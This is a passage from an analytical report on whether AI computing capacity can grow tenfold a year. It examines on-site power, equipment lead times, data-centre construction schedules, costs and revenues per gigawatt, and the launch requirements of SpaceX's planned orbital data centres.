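On-site generation also costs more. Nishball and colleagues estimate $15–20 million per megawatt for a site with its own generation, which is about $4 million more than a grid-connected site when the midpoints of the ranges are compared. They also estimate that opening a 200 MW site six months early is worth $400–500 million, or $2–2.5 million per megawatt. At that rate, a developer who saves a year roughly breaks even, and one who avoids a five-year queue gains much more than the extra cost.

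On-site generators supplied less than 7% of the AI data-centre capacity added in 2025, and Nishball and colleagues expect them to supply half of the additions by 2028. They count 26 GW of on-site capacity (measured as IT power) confirmed for the end of 2030, and expect the final number to be much higher. The IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* gives 15–27 GW of on-site gas by 2030, mostly in the United States. Satellite images show only about a fifth of the planned American projects have started clearing land or building.

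A data centre without a grid connection needs more generating capacity than its demand, because some generators will be out of service and the load varies. The IEA calculates that developers have to build 30–70% extra. To power 100 GW of new data centres a year this way, they would need 130 to 170 GW of generators. Ghosh and colleagues put the output of small gas turbines at about 30 to 60 MW each, so developers would need roughly 2,200 to 5,700 of them a year.

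These sites use batteries to absorb rapid swings in demand. AI servers' power draw can change by more than half their rating within a second, while a gas turbine can change its output by only 10–15% a minute. Lithium-ion batteries respond in about a tenth of a second, which lets the turbines run steadily. The IEA expects data centres to have 20–25 GW of batteries by 2030.

### Turbines and transformers

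Demand for generating equipment has grown faster than factories can expand. Orders for gas turbines rose by 70% in 2025, according to the IEA. Nishball and colleagues write that the main manufacturers, such as GE Vernova and Siemens Energy, have little capacity left for projects due to start before the end of the decade. The IEA doubts that on-site gas will be any faster than connecting to the grid if many developers choose it at once.

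The wait varies greatly by type of equipment. The figure for new gas turbines comes from Crosier, Onghai and Sircar (2026), in *AI for AI*, and probably refers to the large machines that utilities buy. The others come from Ghosh and colleagues:

| Equipment | Time from order to delivery or connection |
|---|---|
| Batteries | 9–15 months |
| Small gas turbines | 18–24 months |
| Main substation transformers | 3–4.3 years |
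| Grid connection | 4–5 years |
| New gas turbines | 5–7 years |

A wait of five to seven years implies that turbine makers hold orders for roughly that many years of production. A utility that orders a large turbine today would receive it between late 2031 and late 2033. So large gas plants that open by the end of 2029 will mostly use turbines already ordered.

Small turbines and batteries are the main exceptions, and Ghosh and colleagues build their plan around them. In the first 24 months, a developer uses them to open part of the site, distributing the power at medium voltage so that the site doesn't need a main transformer yet. The transformer arrives in about the third year and the grid connection in the fourth or fifth, after which some of the turbines become backup.

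Transformers are a problem for most projects, whether or not they connect to the grid. Their cores need a special magnetic steel that only a few companies make. New factories for turbines, transformers and this steel are the last and most expensive source of supply, and Nishball and colleagues expect them to push the cost of a data centre above $20 million per megawatt. They give no exact figure because it depends on whether the industry needs tens or hundreds of gigawatts.

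Chip factories would compete for the same equipment. Terafab alone would draw more than 10 GW at full size.

### Forecasts to 2030

None of the main forecasts comes close to tenfold growth in a year:

| Forecast | What it covers | Start | 2030 | Growth per year | Tenfold time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IEA | Electricity for all data centres, world | 485 TWh in 2025 | 950 TWh | 14% | 17 years |
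| IEA | Electricity for AI-focused data centres, world | 2025 level | 3 times as much | 25% | 10 years |
| EPRI with Epoch AI | AI power capacity, world | 10 GW in 2025 | Over 100 GW | 60–70% | 4.3–4.9 years |
| EPRI | Electricity for all data centres, US | About 185 TWh in 2024 | 380–790 TWh | 13–27% | 9–19 years |
| Nishball and colleagues | Data-centre capacity outside China | 89 GW in 2026 | Up to 338 GW | 40% | 7 years |

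The IEA's central forecast looks low. It has annual data-centre demand rising by 465 TWh over five years, which is equivalent to an average load of 53 GW. If data centres run at 70% of capacity on average, that requires about 76 GW of new capacity, or 15 GW a year. The AI chips sold in 2025 need about 20 GW, so the forecast implies that yearly additions will level off or fall. Even at 50% average use, additions would be 21 GW a year, about the same as in 2025. The IEA expects shortages of chips and energy equipment to limit growth over the next few years, and sees more room for growth after 2030.

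*Scaling Intelligence* (2025), by Epoch AI and EPRI, a US research institute for the electricity industry, starts from 10 GW of AI capacity worldwide and projects capacity in 2030 in four ways. Extending the growth in installed chips gives 120 GW, and assuming an aggressive expansion of chip production gives 140 GW. The projection based on investment by the large cloud companies is 100 GW if that investment keeps growing by 40% a year, but only 60 GW if growth slows to 5%.

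Epoch AI has since estimated that the world had about 30 GW by the end of 2025, three times EPRI's starting point. Reaching 100 GW by the end of 2030 would then take growth of only 27% a year. If capacity instead kept growing by 60–70% a year, it would reach 315 to 425 GW, with about 120 to 175 GW added in 2030 alone. Those 2030 additions would exceed Nishball and colleagues' optimistic forecast for data-centre capacity, which works out to about 62 GW of additions a year from 2027 to 2030.

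EPRI's newer forecast, in *Powering Intelligence* by Blanford, Wilson and colleagues, covers only the United States and includes ordinary data centres and bitcoin mines as well as AI. It puts their combined share of American electricity use at 9–17% by 2030, up from 4–5% today, and their IT capacity at 56–132 GW. The ranges are wide because nobody knows how many planned sites developers will finish. Blanford and colleagues warn against treating announced capacity as a forecast of peak demand.

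Sources disagree most about AI's share of the world's electricity. The IEA expects all data centres to use about 3% in 2030, while Nishball and colleagues expect AI alone to use just under 5%. If world consumption grows as the IEA forecasts, 5% would be about 1,700 TWh, nearly twice the IEA's figure for all data centres.

### Will power run out before chips?

Musk says electricity on the ground will run short within a few years, because utilities can't connect data centres fast enough and turbine makers are sold out. Many analysts have shared some version of this view. An earlier report by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, called power the main technological barrier to building very large AI data centres in the United States. *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, starts from the premise that electricity limits American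 computing capacity more acutely than chips or data do.

Nishball and colleagues compare this to the "peak oil" fears of the 1970s. Many people expected oil production to reach a geological limit, but higher prices made it worthwhile to drill in more difficult places, and better technology later made such drilling cheaper. Nishball and colleagues expect data centres to move in the same way from the grid to bitcoin mines, then to on-site generation and new factories. Ostrovsky similarly argues that electricity is cheap compared with chips, so a company that can afford the chips can probably afford the power.

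The prices support them. Nishball and colleagues put the cost of on-site electricity at $110–170 per megawatt-hour, while grid power can already cost around $150 in major American markets. Consider a gigawatt of computers running constantly on the most expensive on-site power, with another 40% for cooling and losses:

8.76 million MWh × 1.4 × $170 ≈ $2.1 billion a year

Nishball and colleagues estimate that the same gigawatt earns $12–13 billion a year in revenue. Electricity would cost about a sixth of that, or about a third if its price doubled. If AI revenue per gigawatt doesn't fall, expensive electricity alone won't stop construction.

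But willingness to pay doesn't ensure that anyone builds a power plant in time. PJM, which runs the grid in 13 states and Washington, DC, holds auctions in which it pays plant owners to guarantee supply for a future year. Crosier and colleagues report that its July 2026 auction attracted only about 525 MW of new supply for 2028–29, although PJM had raised its forecast of demand for that year by roughly 2,000 MW. They argue that, apart from slow construction, investors can rationally stop building while demand is still growing, because each new plant lowers the price that all plants earn.

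Other customers may also have to pay more for electricity. Crosier and colleagues model the Texas grid with data-centre demand rising by 6 GW a year. If nobody builds new power plants, the average wholesale price rises from $30 to $60 per megawatt-hour in ten years, and data centres crowd out households and ordinary businesses. That result depends on the assumption that data centres will tolerate much higher prices than anyone else, which is reasonable given the revenue figures. It suggests that political opposition could limit grid supply before physical shortages do. Data centres with their own generators avoid most of this problem, which is another reason to expect more of them.

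The figures support Musk's critics until about 2028. Flexible data centres could free 76 GW, about twice the 40 GW deficit forecast for America in 2030, and developers have also confirmed 26 GW of on-site power. If AI chip output in gigawatts grows 1.5-fold a year from 2025, about the recent growth rate of TSMC's advanced wafers, the new chips will need about 30 GW in 2026, 45 GW in 2027 and 68 GW in 2028. They would not exceed the 62 GW a year that Nishball and colleagues forecast for data centres until 2028.

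After that, the answer is much less certain. The 26 GW of confirmed on-site power comes to only about 5 GW a year, so most of the 62 GW has to come from the grid or from unannounced projects. If those projects don't appear, power could become a tighter limit than chips in 2028 or 2029. But chip output may well be growing more slowly than 1.5-fold by then, because AI already takes most of the advanced wafers.

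SemiAnalysis models a scenario in which Musk is right and data-centre construction on the ground peaks in 2028, then stays low for decades. But the low construction rate is an assumption, so the scenario isn't evidence for his view.

Musk's plans are hard to reconcile with an imminent power shortage. SpaceX's target of 15 to 20 GW of power and cooling on the ground by the end of 2027 is about as much as the IEA expects from all on-site gas generation at the world's data centres by 2030. Part of SpaceX's supply will come from the grid, but the company would still have to secure most of a gigawatt every month.

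His argument is much stronger for the later steps of his schedule. American power plants planned for 2026 would support only about 30 GW of new AI data centres even if the plants served no other customers, so 100 GW a year would have to be spread across many countries. Supplying that 100 GW with on-site gas would take at least 20 times as much new gas capacity as American developers planned to connect to the grid in 2026.

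## Building and paying for data centres

Data centres also take time to build. At its Colossus 2 site, SpaceX went from clearing land to nearly 1 GW of working computers in 16 months, while other builders have taken two to three years. For the later steps of Musk's schedule, money is a harder problem than construction. At roughly $50 billion per gigawatt, adding 100 GW a year would cost $5 trillion a year, or about 4% of world output.

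### From cleared land to working computers

A gigawatt site is usually a campus of near-identical buildings. OpenAI's 875-acre site at Abilene, Texas, has eight buildings, each with about 103 MW of IT power. About 3,000 people were working there in July 2025, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*.

Epoch AI dates the stages of construction from satellite images, permits and company statements. At a newer OpenAI campus in nearby Shackelford County, the developer Vantage began clearing land in August 2025, started on the first building's steel frame in January 2026 and was roofing it by April. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Shackelford* takes a construction end date of February 2027 from a state filing and adds six months for installing and testing the equipment. The first 140 MW would therefore start operating in August 2027, two years after clearing began. The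 other nine buildings would follow within 15 months, because crews work on several at once.

Developers can also seek permits and arrange power during construction. At Abilene, the developer Crusoe began clearing land in mid-2024 and finished the first building's shell that December. It ordered its first ten gas turbines the same month and applied for an air permit for them in January 2025, according to Cleanview, a firm that tracks energy projects. The first phase opened that September, four months before Crusoe finished the 360 MW power plant. According to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*, an existing 200 MW substation could supply the first two buildings while Crusoe built a 1 GW substation for the rest.

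| Stage | Example | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| Clearing land and laying foundations | Shackelford, August 2025 to January 2026 | 5–6 months |
| Frame, walls and roof | Abilene's first building, September to December 2024 | About 3 months |
| On-site power plant, from first turbine order | Abilene, December 2024 to January 2026 | About 13 months |
| Delivering and installing chips | Abilene's first building, June to September 2025 | About 3 months |
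| Finished shell to working computers | Abilene's first building, December 2024 to September 2025 | About 9 months |

When Epoch AI has no better evidence, it assumes 150 days between a finished roof and a working building. That looks optimistic, since Abilene's first building took about nine months and Epoch AI's own estimates for later buildings at Amazon's New Carlisle site range from about six to nine months.

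The next table gives total times for five sites. The figures for the other three come from Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*, *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* and *Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta*.

| Site | Land clearing began | First computers running | Later milestone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 (SpaceX) | February 2025 | 239 MW after 8 months | 946 MW after 16 months |
| New Carlisle (Amazon) | February 2024 | 398 MW after 16 months | 910 MW after 25 months |
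| Abilene (OpenAI) | May 2024 | 103 MW after 16 months | 824 MW after 29 months |
| Fairwater Atlanta (Microsoft) | April 2023 | 321 MW after 30 months | 636 MW after 38 months |
| Shackelford (OpenAI) | August 2025 | 140 MW after 24 months (expected) | 1,400 MW after 39 months (expected) |

SpaceX saved time at Colossus 2 by starting with an existing building. It had done the same at the first Colossus, a former Electrolux factory that already had a strong floor, loading bays and industrial zoning. Ambition Capital's *The Race for the Warm Shell*, an investor newsletter, estimates that a typical new project spends most of its first year on groundwork, foundations, steel and outer walls. SpaceX also put its gas turbines just across the state line in Mississippi, possibly to get faster approval.

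### How often the schedules slip

In November 2025 Epoch AI forecast when five American sites would reach 1 GW of facility power. It expected New Carlisle to get there in January 2026, Colossus 2 in February and Abilene in July. Judging by Epoch AI's later estimates, New Carlisle was about two months late, and Colossus 2 and Abilene were about four months late. Microsoft's Atlanta site and Meta's Prometheus still seem to have been below 1 GW in November 2026. But Epoch AI had called the Atlanta site borderline, and it has since removed some Prometheus buildings from its count.

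Builders sometimes change their plans midway. Microsoft paused the second phase of its Wisconsin site in January 2025 and later regraded the land for a different design. According to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026), OpenAI dropped plans to expand Abilene from 1.2 to 2.1 GW, and Microsoft took over the adjacent 900 MW site. Lordstown, Ohio, which has another OpenAI site, has banned future data centres.

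These delays of a few months don't amount to a collapse in construction. News outlets claimed in 2026 that half of that year's planned American data centres had been delayed or cancelled. SemiAnalysis replied that its forecast for the end of 2026 had moved in six months by only about 1% for sites that the big cloud companies build themselves, and by less than 5% for sites they rent. Both can be true, because a building delayed by two to four months is often still finished in the same calendar year. The delays matter more for tenfold growth, because a company that plans to increase its rate of building tenfold in a year would be at less than half the planned rate if it ran four months late.

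### SpaceX's ground programme

SpaceX's data centres on the ground are the best evidence that very fast growth is possible. The company reported 1.4 GW of computing in mid-2026, 3.5 times as much as the year before, when it had about 0.4 GW, according to Bavto (2026).

Knuhtsen, Eliahou Ontiveros and Patel (2026) report in *Elon Is Doing It Again* that SpaceX had another 3.6 GW under construction at several sites by November. They have identified more than 9 GW of capacity in all and think SpaceX's latest target of about 13 GW by the end of 2027 is possible. Some of the new sites are on its rocket campus at Starbase, Texas.

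SpaceX put up the frame of a Memphis building called MiniHard in March 2026. In August, Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues expected it to reach 450–500 MW about five months after the frame went up. Knuhtsen and colleagues expect the next building, just over the Mississippi state line, to take about four months. These times exclude groundwork and are less than half the equivalent time for Abilene's first two buildings, which was 12 months according to Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More*.

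Epoch AI's record suggests that SpaceX builds fast, but not quite that fast. In mid-June the third building at Colossus 2 had half a roof, and Epoch AI expected it to be finished in February 2027. By late November Epoch AI had raised its estimate for the whole site from 946 to 1,246 MW, making Colossus 2 the largest site in the world by IT power. If the third building is MiniHard, its first 300 MW took up to eight months from the start of work on the frame.

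SpaceX was also still below its target of more than 2 GW by the end of 2026. Colossus 2 and the roughly 350 MW at the first Colossus come to about 1.6 GW. This estimate could easily be off by a few hundred megawatts.

Suppose SpaceX does start 2027 with 2 GW. Its growth that year then depends on how much of the plan it completes:

| What SpaceX completes in 2027 | Total at the end of 2027 | Growth in one year |
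|---|---|---|
| Only the 3.6 GW under construction in November | 5.6 GW | 2.8-fold |
| All the capacity SemiAnalysis has identified | 9 GW | 4.5-fold |
| SpaceX's full target | 13 GW | 6.5-fold |

The first row may be slightly high, because some of the 3.6 GW could open before the end of 2026. The second row would be 11 GW, or 5.5-fold growth, if the 9 GW excludes capacity that is already running.

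Annual additions would grow even faster than the total. SpaceX had about 0.6 GW at the end of 2025, so reaching 2 GW means adding 1.4 GW in 2026. To reach 13 GW, it would have to add 11 GW in 2027, nearly eight times as much. Among targets for data centres on the ground with identified sites, this one comes closest to tenfold growth in a year.

The site list comes from analysts who sell it to subscribers, so outsiders can't check most of it. The power supply is also unfinished. Knuhtsen and colleagues count just over 8 GW of power under Musk's control, which is less than the data-centre capacity they have identified. They write that SpaceX often finds power for a site after construction has begun. But the company has expanded its power supply quickly before, when its Mississippi plant grew from 27 turbines (about 0.5 GW) in February 2026 to 69 (more than 1.2 GW) in July.

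### Why an industry can't grow like one company

Most of SpaceX's growth in 2027 would come from taking a larger share of the industry's supplies. Assume that the world's AI chip output grows 1.5-fold, from 30 GW of facility power in 2026 to 45 GW in 2027. That is about 21 and 32 GW of IT power. SpaceX's share of the new capacity would rise from 6.5% to 34%:

growth in SpaceX's additions = growth in its share × growth in the industry's output

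7.9 ≈ 5.2 × 1.5

This couldn't happen again in 2028, because even if SpaceX took every AI chip in the world that year, its share would only triple. If chip output also rose another 1.5-fold, SpaceX's additions could grow at most 4.4-fold. Musk seems to be counting on a larger share, since he told investors that SpaceX would receive "a very significant percentage" of Nvidia's chips in 2027, according to Fortune.

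A single company can also expand by buying an empty factory, outbidding its rivals for turbines or bringing in electricians from other projects. Dwarkesh Podcast's *Thoughts on the AI buildout* points out that the big cloud companies used to reuse sites and power equipment from old steel mills and car factories, but now build from scratch and compete for the same inputs. But when they all expand together, the makers of copper wire, transformers and switchgear have to build more factories.

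Labour is another shared limit. If each site takes two years to build, adding 100 GW a year means having about 200 GW under construction at any time. At Abilene's rate of 3,000 workers for 1.2 GW, that would take about 500,000 workers on site. Nishball and colleagues think factory-built modules can cut on-site labour by more than half, but the remaining work still includes a lot of skilled work.

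The supply of large sites is growing, though not tenfold a year. The five largest sites in Epoch AI's November ranking of planned capacity should have a combined 9.1 GW of IT power on completion in 2027 and 2028. At their average size, adding 100 GW a year would require about 55 new sites annually. American developers have proposed more than 70 gigawatt-scale sites since ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, according to Cleanview's *The World's Largest Planned Data Center Is Running Into Trouble*. Uptime Institute's *Giant data centers* (2026) finds that developers proposed large sites in the first half of 2026 at about the same record pace as in 2025.

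In SemiAnalysis's most optimistic projection, data centre capacity outside China grows from 89 GW in 2026 to 338 GW in 2030, well short of tenfold a year. If growth were steady, at about 1.4-fold a year, builders would add 35 GW in 2027, 49 GW in 2028, 69 GW in 2029 and 96 GW in 2030. The industry would therefore approach 100 GW a year about a year after Musk hopes that SpaceX alone might launch at that rate. The projection includes ordinary data centres as well as AI ones. It is plausible, since Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues report that Microsoft alone had contracted for more than 10 GW by early August 2026, mostly for late 2027 and 2028.

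### What a gigawatt costs

Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues use a round figure of $50 billion per gigawatt. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power: $26 billion for servers and networks and $12 billion for land, buildings and utilities. Its figure is about $30 billion per gigawatt of facility power.

Most of the difference seems to be in the price of the computers. Nishball and colleagues price a small cluster of 16 B300 chips on the ground at $1.4 million, including its share of the building. It draws 30.5 kW:

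$1.4 million / 30.5 kW ≈ $46 billion per GW

The servers, network and storage account for at least $32 billion of that, compared with Epoch AI's $26 billion. OpenAI's Stargate programme has a budget of $500 billion. If the budget covers only the sites that together have a little over 9 GW of facility power, that is about $55 billion per gigawatt.

SpaceX's accounts fit the lower figure better. *The Eye-Watering Sum SpaceX Spent Last Year Reveals What's Really Coming Next* (Phillips, 2026) reports that the company's AI division spent $12.7 billion on capital investment in 2025 and $7.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026. Fortune (2026) gives nearly $16 billion for the second quarter. The total is about $36 billion, close to Epoch AI's estimate of $35.8 billion for the 946 MW then running at Colossus 2. The match is partly luck, because some of the money went to other sites or future equipment,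 and a company can pay for equipment long after the equipment starts running.

Epoch AI finds that the price of AI chips per watt has stayed almost flat. Building ten times as many gigawatts therefore costs about ten times as much, even though computing gets cheaper as each gigawatt does more of it.

| Capacity added per year | Cost at $50 billion per GW | Cost at $38 billion per GW | Higher cost compared with big cloud companies' 2026 spending | Higher cost as a share of world output |
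|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 GW | $500 billion | $380 billion | 70% | 0.4% |
| 100 GW | $5 trillion | $3.8 trillion | 7 times | 4% |
| 1,000 GW | $50 trillion | $38 trillion | 70 times | 42% |

The table uses a world output of roughly $120 trillion a year. The spending figure of $716 billion comes from Creative Strategies' *The AI Infrastructure Buildout* and covers all capital investment by the largest cloud companies.

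The world invests roughly a quarter of its economic output, including what it spends on houses, roads and factories. Building a terawatt of data centres a year would cost more than all of that investment. Investors could not fund it, however willing they were, unless AI had first made the world economy much larger or the hardware much cheaper. Putting the computers in orbit would currently cost even more.

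### Who could pay for 100 GW a year

Spending $5 trillion a year is far beyond what the current investors can afford, though it isn't physically impossible. The big cloud companies' capital spending rose 1.6-fold, from about $437 billion in 2025 to $716 billion in 2026. According to Creative Strategies, many Wall Street estimates for 2027 exceed $850 billion. Spending near that figure would be about 1.2 times the 2026 level.

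Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle have mostly paid for data centres out of their own earnings, but in June 2026 Epoch AI projected that their capital spending would overtake their operating cash flow in the third quarter. They would then have to borrow, sell shares or use their savings. If their cash flow roughly equals their 2026 capital spending, building 100 GW a year would cost about seven times that cash flow.

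Money may be less of a constraint for the next few years. In August, Epoch AI concluded from a case study of Anthropic that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to growth. Spending on AI data centres, hardware and networks reached 1.4% of American output in the first quarter of 2026, up from 0.7% earlier, so one or two more doublings are conceivable.

SpaceX's plan to add 11 GW in 2027 would cost $550 billion at $50 billion per gigawatt, or about $420 billion at Epoch AI's rate. Its AI division was spending at an annual rate of $64 billion in the second quarter of 2026, so it would need to spend six to nine times as much. According to S&P Global (2026), the whole company is aiming for revenue at an annual rate of $100 billion by the end of 2026, which is still much less than the plan would cost.

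Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues expect Nvidia to help SpaceX close the gap by financing some of the chips it sells to the company, which would explain why Musk promised to use only Nvidia's systems for SpaceX's AI computing. They also expect customers to pay very high rents for computers that are ready within three to five months. But SpaceX's deals with Anthropic and Google let those customers cancel at 90 days' notice. This makes it easier for customers to sign but leaves SpaceX and its lenders with most of the risk if demand falls.

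Investors have already shown some resistance. SpaceX's shares fell by 6–8% in after-hours trading on the day in August when it reported AI spending more than double what analysts had expected. In Axios' *SpaceX tops revenue expectations in first earnings report after IPO* (2026), S&P analyst Melissa Otto said that investors increasingly doubt the returns will match the cash needed.

### What a gigawatt earns

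Published estimates of yearly revenue per gigawatt range from $12 billion to more than $100 billion. They differ mainly because they describe different sellers:

| Yearly revenue per GW | Who earns it, and from what |
|---|---|
| About $12 billion | A cloud company renting out chips at $3 an hour |
| $12–13 billion | A cloud company, under recent large AI contracts |
| About $14 billion | Microsoft, renting capacity to OpenAI |
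| $30–50 billion | SpaceX, renting out large clusters at short notice |
| Over $100 billion | OpenAI or Anthropic, selling the use of their models |

The second estimate comes from Nishball and colleagues and the others from Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues. The lowest one is easy to reproduce. A gigawatt of IT power supports about 451,000 B300 chips, and a year has 8,760 hours:

451,000 × 8,760 × $3 ≈ $11.9 billion

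OpenAI's accounts suggest that it paid a similar price. It spent $16.3 billion on cloud computing in 2025, while its capacity grew from 0.6 to 1.9 GW. If its average capacity was about 1.25 GW, it paid about $13 billion per gigawatt for the year.

A $50 billion data centre that earns $12.5 billion a year in rent takes four years to earn back its cost, or nearly five after paying for expensive on-site electricity. It can be profitable if its chips stay useful for longer than that, but it leaves little room for a fall in rents.

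SpaceX's higher rents depend on scarcity. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues write that at $30–50 billion per GW a year, SpaceX recovers its investment in less than a year. By their own cost figure, it would take exactly a year at the top price and 20 months at the bottom, before running costs. They also project that SpaceX's annual revenue rate could reach $300 billion by the end of 2027, which equals the rent on 6 GW at the top price. At ordinary rents, 6 GW would bring in about $75 billion a year.

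SemiAnalysis reached its estimate of more than $100 billion by simulating how much text a cluster of GB300 systems could process on coding tasks, then multiplying that by the prices that OpenAI and Anthropic charge software developers. The estimate is what a gigawatt could earn if it only served paying customers at list prices. But AI companies also use their computers to train new models and serve free users, and they need spare capacity for busy hours. They also pay rent to the cloud companies out of this revenue, so the figures in the table can't be added together.

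All of these estimates describe a market where computing is scarce, and a tenfold increase in supply would probably lower prices. Five years of building at 100 GW a year would add 500 GW. At $12.5 billion per gigawatt a year, cloud companies would need $6.25 trillion in annual rent, about 5% of today's world output. At $100 billion per gigawatt, AI companies would have to earn $50 trillion a year. Today's highest revenue figures therefore can't justify building on that scale unless AI greatly enlarges the economy.

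## Putting the capacity in orbit

SpaceX plans to avoid slow grid connections and building permits by launching its computers into space. If its satellites are as light as the company assumes, launching 1 GW of capacity a year would take about 100 flights of Starship, its largest rocket, and 100 GW a year would take about 10,000 flights, or 27 a day. Starship had reached orbit twice by the end of November 2026.

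### The AI1 satellite

The first design, AI1, is roughly one rack of AI servers with its own power plant and cooling system. Its computers draw 120 kW in normal use and 150 kW at peak, according to a report from the Chinese business outlet Yicai (胡, 2026, *SpaceX获首张“太空数据中心许可证”，马斯克太空算力愿景更近了*). Nishball and colleagues estimate that a cluster of 16 Nvidia B300 chips draws 30.5 kW, including servers and networking, so an AI1 could run about 63 to 79 of these chips.

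Most of the satellite is solar array. Tom's Hardware reports that the array produces 250 watts per square metre, so at peak the computers need:

150,000 W / 250 W per m² = 600 m²

*FCC greenlights SpaceX's million-strong orbital data center constellation* (Szondy, 2026) describes satellites 70–75 metres across, which is longer than two tennis courts end to end.

Most satellites in low orbit spend about 40% of their time in the Earth's shadow. A "dawn-dusk" orbit avoids nearly all of this by following the line between day and night. Nishball and colleagues put the remaining darkness at up to 35 minutes a day. Running an AI1 at full power for 35 minutes takes about 88 kilowatt-hours, roughly what a large electric car's battery holds.

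Cooling is harder. On the ground, air and water carry heat away from the chips. In a vacuum, a satellite can lose heat only by radiating it, mostly as infrared light:

heat radiated per m² = ε × σ × T⁴

Here T is the radiator's temperature in kelvin, σ is a physical constant (5.67 × 10⁻⁸) and ε measures how well the surface radiates, with a maximum of 1. If ε is 0.9, a surface at 57 °C (330 kelvin) sheds about 605 watts per square metre. AI1's radiators radiate from both faces, so shedding 150 kW takes at least 124 m² of panel at that temperature and 181 m² at 27 °C. Designers therefore want to run the radiators hot, but the chips limit how hot they can go.

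Real radiators need more area than this because they also absorb heat from the Sun and the Earth. The International Space Station's system removes 70 kW with 325 m² of radiator and cost $340–500 million, according to Nishball and colleagues. Its technology is 30 years old, but with radiators that performed the same, an AI1 would need about 700 m², more than the area of its solar array.

Orbital data centres need no cooling water. Marcia Smith (2026), in *FCC Approves Elon Musk’s One Million Orbital Data Centers*, attributes this to the cold of space, but the cold helps little because there is almost nothing around the satellite to carry heat away.

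Doubling a satellite's computing roughly doubles the area of both its solar array and its radiators. That keeps the first satellites small, so a gigawatt in orbit consists of thousands of satellites connected by lasers. Signals that hop between several satellites can take 30–80 milliseconds to reach a user's side of the world, which is acceptable for answering most requests. Training a large model across many satellites would be much harder because the chips have to exchange data constantly, so a gigawatt in orbit would be worth less to some AI developers than a gigawatt in one building.

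### Satellites, tonnes and launches

A gigawatt takes about 6,700 AI1s at peak power, or 8,300 at normal power. To reach an annualised rate of 1 GW, SpaceX would have to launch about 550 to 700 of them in a month. The company has more than 11,000 satellites in orbit, according to Newsweek's *FCC Approves 1 Million SpaceX Satellites as China AI Race Heats Up*. It began launching its Starlink internet satellites in large batches in 2019, so it has added an average of about 120 a month, not counting those that have since burned up.

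At SpaceX's assumed 100 kW of computing per tonne, an AI1 would weigh 1.2 to 1.5 tonnes. The next table combines that assumption with a Starship payload of 100 tonnes, about what SpaceX designed the current version to carry to low orbit.

| Computing launched per year | AI1 satellites | Mass | Starship launches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 GW | 6,700–8,300 | 10,000 tonnes | 100 |
| 10 GW | 67,000–83,000 | 100,000 tonnes | 1,000 |
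| 100 GW | 670,000–830,000 | 1 million tonnes | 10,000 |
| 1,000 GW | 6.7–8.3 million | 10 million tonnes | 100,000 |

The real number of launches would probably be higher. Dawn-dusk orbits run slightly against the Earth's rotation, so a rocket can carry less to them. Folded satellites might also fill Starship's payload bay before they reach its weight limit.

The satellites could also be much heavier than SpaceX assumes. Nishball and colleagues estimate that launching a 30.5 kW cluster of Nvidia servers in 2026, with its solar array and radiators, would cost $1.6 million. They put launch costs on Falcon 9, SpaceX's current workhorse rocket, at about $1,400–1,800 per kilogram. If they used the middle of that range, the cluster weighs about a tonne:

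$1.6 million / $1,600 per kg = 1,000 kg

This is about 30 kW per tonne, less than a third of SpaceX's figure. At that ratio, 1 GW a year would take about 330 Starship launches, and 100 GW about 33,000. SpaceX can probably do better with computers designed for orbit, but it hasn't yet flown a satellite that shows how much better.

Even the lighter satellites would require launching far more mass than anyone does now. SpaceX flew about 165 Falcon 9 missions in 2025. The heaviest regular loads were batches of Starlink satellites weighing about 17 tonnes, so the year's total was at most about 2,800 tonnes. SpaceX launches the great majority of the world's satellite mass, so the world total wasn't much higher. Launching 1 GW a year would take at least 3.5 times SpaceX's 2025 total, and 100 GW a year would take more than 350 times that total.

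### Starship after its November flight

The plan depends on Starship because Falcon 9 can't launch enough mass. Putting 1 GW into orbit each year would mean launching about 830 tonnes a month, or 49 full Falcon 9 loads, but SpaceX flew the rocket only about 14 times a month in 2025.

Starship first reached orbit on 28 September 2026, on its 14th test flight. It released its first working Starlink satellites and completed nearly two orbits (Boyle 2026, *SpaceX's Starship Rocket Does Its Job During First Orbital Flight*). One of the booster's 33 engines and one of the upper stage's six shut down early, and the mission was shorter than planned.

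Starship's 15th flight took off on 13 November. SpaceX diverted the booster to the Gulf of Mexico, where it exploded, but the upper stage reached orbit and delivered 26 Starlink satellites, according to Broadband Breakfast's *SpaceX’s Starship Soars Into Orbit* (2026). The next day SpaceX caught the returning upper stage at the launch site. *SpaceX Catches Starship In Landing After Orbital Flight for First Time* (Jewett, 2026) calls the catch a major milestone.

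Cheap and frequent launches depend on reusing both stages. SpaceX had caught boosters on earlier test flights and has now recovered each stage at least once, though never both on an orbital flight. It still has to show that an upper stage can return from orbit and fly again soon with little repair. If each upper stage flew once a week, 10,000 launches a year would need about 190 of them in service.

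The first step of Musk's schedule leaves almost no time for this. 胡 reports that SpaceX's president, Gwynne Shotwell, expects the first AI1s to launch at the end of 2027, after the company tests computing hardware on its Starlink satellites. CNA's *SpaceX aims to launch orbital AI computing tests* (2026) also gives the end of 2027, but as the date for tests.

Reaching a rate of 1 GW a year in December 2027 would take eight or nine Starship launches that month, each with a full load of AI1s. Starship has made 15 flights in the three and a half years since its first test, about one every three months. SpaceX would have to fly it more than twenty times as often, within weeks of launching the first satellite of a new type. This is very unlikely, even if everything works on the first attempt.

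The later steps would need about 83 launches a month by December 2028 and 830 a month by December 2029. The schedule implies launching roughly 43 GW over those two years, which would take about 4,300 flights.

SpaceX doesn't yet have permission to launch that often. In *Starmind*, Canales (2026) counts about 145 Starship launches a year that regulators have approved or cleared at three sites. If each carried 100 tonnes, SpaceX could launch about 1.5 GW of computing a year at its own figure for satellite weight, but only about 0.4 GW at the weight implied by SemiAnalysis's launch costs. Both estimates assume that Starship carries nothing else, although SpaceX also needs it for Starlink and NASA's Moon missions.

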